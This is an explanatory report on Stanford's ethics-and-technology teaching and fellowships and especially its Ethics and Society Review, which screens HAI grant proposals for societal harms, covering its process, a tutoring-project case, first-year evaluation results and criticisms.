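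Each 2026 fellow receives $15,000 in three installments for a 12-month project, and the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society pays for trips to Stanford at the beginning and end. The terms in the center's *Ethics and Technology Practitioner Fellowship* exclude academic research. Fellows can instead produce work such as model legislation, an online tool or a new professional association.

*Introducing the First Cohort of Ethics and Technology Practitioner Fellows*, from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes fairly concrete plans for the first group. Omar Solis, a software engineer, wanted to build a public data portal where communities could track surveillance technology such as license plate readers. João Paulo Gomes planned a guide to help Brazilian civil society groups test AI systems for weaknesses. The fellows were due to present their work in November 2025.

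### The minor and newer projects

Students who want more than a module or a single course can take the Ethics and Technology minor. It requires six courses worth at least 25 units, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Ethics and Technology Minor*. One must be in moral or political philosophy and another in the ethics of technology. CS 182, under its ethics course number, meets the second requirement. The electives include genetics, neuroscience, biosecurity and military technology.

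The center also gave students a place to present their own research at the first Tethicon, on May 2, 2025. The program included 14 posters and seven student-led discussions (McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, *Tethicon, Tech + Ethics Students Research Showcase on May 2nd*, 2025). Topics included caste bias in AI, ride-hailing in rural America and the use of language models in military operations.

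On June 1, 2026, the center and Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 program sponsored a conference on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. According to Stanford University's *Conference on Ethics and Agentic AI* (2026), the questions included in what sense these systems are really agents and whether they threaten humanity. Philosopher Michael Bratman was to give a keynote, and Reich was to interview or debate James Manyika, a senior Google executive, in a "fireside chat."

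AI has also created an ethical problem in the classroom. In the CS 182 syllabus, Reich and Sahami warn that generative AI can support learning but also gives students opportunities to cheat. They treat submitting AI-generated work as one's own as an honor code violation. For *The Ethical Use of AI in Education*, published in 2026, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society interviewed 25 students and talked to 15 professors. The center found that AI had eroded trust between students and professors, and that almost all the students were anxious about AI. Some morally opposed it, some felt unable to stop using it, and others feared that following the rules put them at a disadvantage.

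The center turned these accounts into seven fictional student profiles and five professor profiles. It suggests that professors consult the student profiles before setting an AI policy, and that students use them to agree on rules before a group project. With so few interviews, the profiles can't show how common each attitude is at Stanford, but they could help start a class discussion.

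## Ethics review before research funding is released

The mock review that Waeiss added to CS 247A was a classroom version of the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), in which a panel of professors considers how a project could harm society. Since 2020, HAI has released certain grants only after this review.

### What US ethics rules leave out

American universities already review research on people through Institutional Review Boards (IRBs), which check studies for risks to participants under federal regulations known as the Common Rule. Under the same regulations, an IRB should not weigh the "possible long-range effects" of applying a study's findings. If a team were testing a stress sensor, an IRB would ask how they plan to protect volunteers' data, but not whether employers might one day use the sensor to watch their staff. Many AI projects never reach an IRB because they study an algorithm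 and have no human participants.

*International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compares the rules for biomedical research in 22 countries. Eight require ethics committees to consider the effects on society, 13 allow it, and only the United States forbids it. The official reason is to stop distant risks from blocking useful research, though Rothstein and colleagues suggest that the rule could also keep IRBs from using benefits to society to excuse harm to participants. They also doubt that IRBs are the best bodies to judge effects on society, since many members lack the expertise and the extra work could be substantial.

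*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, recommends that IRBs also try to reduce research risks to people who are not formally participants. That would probably cover a bystander endangered by a study, but not someone who loses a job years later because a company applied the findings.

### How the review began

Bernstein traces the idea to an email from Satz about a rejected grant application they had both been part of. Satz remarked that IRBs looked at risks to human subjects but not to human society. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Bernstein said that the comment "gave words to much of the uncertainty" of working as a computer scientist. Bernstein's own idea was to tie a review of those wider risks to grant funding, which AI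 researchers need even if they don't need an IRB's permission.

Levi had been pursuing similar goals in the social sciences. The two pitched the idea to HAI's leaders, who introduced them to Magnus because he had long experience with ethics review. James Landay, a computer scientist and associate director of HAI, agreed to a one-year trial beginning in spring 2020. According to Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021), Landay had wanted researchers to consider the effects of AI early in their work, but HAI could only tell them it was important.

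Besides the Hub's grant, the ESR received money from HAI and the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of universities. *STANU Developing An Ethics Review Board for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Satz, Bernstein and Levi, 2021) described the project to the network under its original name, the Ethics Review Board. The National Science Foundation (NSF) later gave the ESR a grant too.

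### From statement to recommendation

Applicants first write a statement, usually about a page long. On the 2020 form, Stanford HAI asked them to describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also had to propose principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and show how their own project would follow them. The founders added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

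Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, a later set of instructions, includes worked examples. In one, an authoritarian government or an employer might use a new sensing algorithm for surveillance. The principle is that the people being sensed should have control, so the researchers could run the algorithm on each user's own device and keep the data there.

HAI first judges the proposals on their academic merit and sends the ESR only those it would like to fund. At least two panelists read each proposal, one representing the project's broad field, such as medicine or engineering, and another bringing a different perspective. Each writes comments and rates their concern from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). The chairs use these scores, which the researchers never see, to help decide which projects the whole panel should discuss.

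After that meeting, every team receives the written comments. The panel clears some projects immediately and asks other teams to reply, usually with more detail or a firmer commitment. The first comments are anonymous, and one of the chairs then handles the correspondence so that the process doesn't damage relations between colleagues. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* reports that this exchange takes one to two weeks.

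The ESR can delay a grant but can't refuse one. Its review ends with a recommendation to HAI, which HAI can decline to follow. If the researchers and the panel can't agree, HAI's executive leaders decide.

The four founders chair the review. The first panel had members from nine departments, including anthropology, computer science, history and sociology. Wenar was on the 2021–22 panel, and Jaeger and Newman served as staff panelists. The founders consulted researchers, HAI and the panelists as they developed the process. They had not yet involved people from outside the university, which they acknowledged was a limitation.

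### The tutoring project

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), which covers the review's first year, describes a large grant for AI tutoring systems. Six professors from computer science, education and psychology planned to test the systems online and in schools. The panel asked them three questions.

The researchers had written that their tools would make teachers more effective and would work alone only where no teacher was available. The panel asked what in the design would make the system better at helping teachers than at replacing them. The team cited research finding that teaching is among the jobs AI is least likely to displace, and promised to design the systems assuming a teacher would be in the room with the student.

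The panel wanted to know whether the students in the data would come from varied backgrounds, and how the team would recruit them. Without that variety, the system might mainly help communities that were already well placed to benefit. The team put one of its members, a specialist in inclusive education, in charge of this part and promised to test whether the system worked for diverse groups.

The researchers wanted the system to keep students engaged over the long term. But an algorithm rewarded for each student who stays may do best by concentrating on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting those most likely to drop out, who are often poorer. The team replied that solving this problem was one of the research's aims, and promised to work with experts on educational equity.

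The panel accepted all three answers. The promise about teachers is the most concrete, because anyone can check whether the finished system is designed for use with a teacher present. The answer on optimization is weaker, though it would have been hard to offer a solution before doing the research.

Other projects changed more. Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, was designing buildings that sense how their occupants are doing and respond to it. The panel worried that employers could use the sensors to monitor workers, which Billington's team hadn't thoroughly considered. Afterward the team looked for new ways to anonymize the data and began studying how people do and don't want others to use their information. Billington also began arguing for privacy in public talks, at the panel's suggestion.

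### What the first year showed

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams to revise their plans or explain them further. Three of the seed-grant teams went through more than one round. The ESR eventually supported every proposal.

For the evaluation, Bernstein and colleagues surveyed only the seed projects. Researchers from 23 of the 35 replied, and 16 people from 15 projects gave interviews between December 2020 and February 2021. All 26 survey respondents were willing to go through the review again, although about eight would do so only if HAI required it. Of the respondents, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project. This figure is imprecise because there were so few replies, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% reported in the journal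 version of the paper, *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021).

The 58% represents 15 people, five of whom only "somewhat" agreed. Four of the 16 interviewees could identify something specific they had changed, and two of those changes were significant. Six more were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work. Five saw no effect. The remaining interviewee thought the review could have had an effect, but had already collected the data the panel asked about.

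Four of the six survey respondents who had gone through a revision, or 67%, said the review had influenced their projects. The Stanford Daily reported this as 67% of the 16 projects whose teams had to respond to the panel, but six of those 16 were large grants, which the survey didn't cover.

The researchers and the panel also noticed somewhat different problems. The table shows how many of the 35 seed proposals raised each of the six most common issues, and how many times the panel brought up the issue in its feedback:

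| Issue | Researchers | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal representation in data or among users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters that belong to an IRB | 14 | 6 |
| Involving a range of people in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel raised at least one new issue for 26 of the 35 projects, including 18 that it cleared without asking for a reply. This is perhaps better evidence for the review than the survey is, since it doesn't depend on researchers' memories or politeness, but it doesn't show that the new issues were important or that anyone acted on them.

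Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. They didn't measure researchers' attitudes or habits before the review, so they can't tell how much the review changed them. A few participants had applied to HAI partly because of the review, and may have been unusually interested in ethics. The analysis was exploratory and tested no hypothesis set in advance. The founders were also evaluating their own program, although they had people from outside the ESR and HAI faculty do the interviews. Satz, who as dean supervised some of the participants, did not take part in the data analysis.

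### The review since then

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million in total. These figures come from Stanford HAI (2024), a submission in which the ESR's leaders advised the NSF on research ethics. Bias came up in 80% of the HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, the worsening of existing inequalities in 60% and loss of privacy in 45%. The ESR had changed its categories since the first year, so these percentages can't show whether any of the risks had become more common. The submission includes no new survey of whether the review affects researchers' plans.

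One case closely resembles Wenar's example of the chemistry professor. Researchers wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. While working through the examples in the ESR's instructions, they realized someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicize the tool's proper uses and monitor who used it, but the panel wanted stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided the existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the ESR for more help. As a result, the ESR began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

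The review was still running in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call with an August 18 deadline, required applicants to include a one-page ESR statement, as did Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*. HAI expected to make about 25 awards of up to $75,000 in the 2026 round, and it listed the ESR's recommendations among its criteria for choosing projects. This may only be a new description of the old arrangement, or the ESR may now have some influence over which projects win.

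It is less clear whether the ESR reviews HAI's other grants. The ESR reviewed the large Hoffman-Yee grants in its first year, but Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* does not mention it and refers applicants elsewhere for the full proposal requirements. Stanford HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics*, for a joint program with Stanford's Hoover Institution, requires an ethics statement of one to three paragraphs, which the ESR may or may not read.

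HAI is the only funder that clearly requires the review. In 2021 the founders were in talks with other Stanford funders and had heard from people in election research, bioengineering, data science and sustainability. They also hoped that other universities would copy the model. CASBS's *A Model for Reducing the Societal Harms of Research* (2022) reports that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for work on expanding it. Some researchers also voluntarily asked the ESR to look at their projects. Yet in the 2024 submission, the ESR's leaders described only their experience with HAI grants and did not mention another university using the process. *Ten simple rules for building and maintaining a responsible data science workflow*, a 2024 guide by other researchers, uses the trial as an example of ethical reflection early in a project.

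CASBS first ran the ESR as part of the Hub, but by November 2024 the four chairs were signing as co-chairs of a McCoy Center program. Rajala, who had managed the review as program director at CASBS, now oversees its partnerships, reviews and fundraising at the McCoy Center, according to the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society's *Betsy Rajala* page. The ESR probably moved in 2023 or 2024, since the Daily's article from about 2023 still placed Rajala at CASBS.

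### Objections

Bernstein expected researchers to complain about red tape, and was surprised that every respondent would go through the review again. None of the interviewees thought the one-page statement was too long, but nearly all said they wouldn't have time for a heavier process. One engineer who had to reply to the panel more than once found the last round "a little bit like busy work," and the review seemed to them much the same as an IRB's. The confusion is understandable, because both researchers and panelists often raised IRB matters in the first year. The ESR now tells applicants to leave those matters out.

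Many researchers asked for more from the review, including examples, training and some indication of which risks were serious. The ESR responded with a list of common risks and possible solutions, though a fixed list could encourage people to copy standard answers. The founders suspected that many of those asking for more material hadn't read what was already available.

A more serious worry is that the panel could become a gatekeeper. The founders wanted panelists to act as coaches, but found that professors naturally behaved like reviewers, and at least one panelist wanted to veto several projects. Levi has said the decisions are "ultimately up to the individual researcher." This is true of the research itself, but a researcher who disagrees with the panel may not get HAI's money.

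Most survey respondents thought the ESR should be able to reject proposals, and only one disagreed. The interviewees were more divided. Several engineers feared that the panel would block important questions because of harms that might never occur, or that funders would start scoring proposals for social good as well as scientific merit. The founders reply that academic freedom is safe because researchers can look for funding elsewhere. This defense works while HAI is the main funder involved, but it would be weaker if the ESR spread as widely as they hope. They accept that they would then need to reconsider the question, and suggest publishing clear principles for the panel's decisions.

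Expanding the reviews would be difficult for practical reasons too. Magnus pointed out that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. The founders estimated that staff or junior scholars could screen out about half the proposals before professors saw them. They have hardly needed to test that estimate so far, because after the first 41 proposals the ESR reviewed only roughly 120 more by November 2024, or about 35 a year.

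Stanford HAI and the ESR's leaders proposed a simpler process for a funder as large as the NSF. NSF applicants already explain how their work could benefit society, so the agency could ask about possible harms in the same place. It could then add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels, which might take less time than setting up a separate review.

Bernstein and colleagues take seriously the opposite danger, that the review is too gentle and only makes research look ethical. The first year gives some reason for concern. In one project, on analyzing satellite-style images for sustainability research, the panelists objected that naming the possibility of misuse did little to prevent it. They suggested further steps but didn't require a reply. All 41 proposals passed, which could mean that the panel helped fix every serious problem or that it was reluctant to stop anyone.

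The founders mainly answer that they never aimed to eliminate all risk, and that researchers have to commit to specific measures. The value of those commitments depends on whether researchers keep them. In 2021 the founders were arranging for HAI to ask each project for an update on ethical issues in the project's annual report. In the 2026 seed grant call, HAI asks for a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but doesn't mention the commitments made to the ESR. Unless the ESR checks separately, a team could drop its commitments unnoticed once it had the money.
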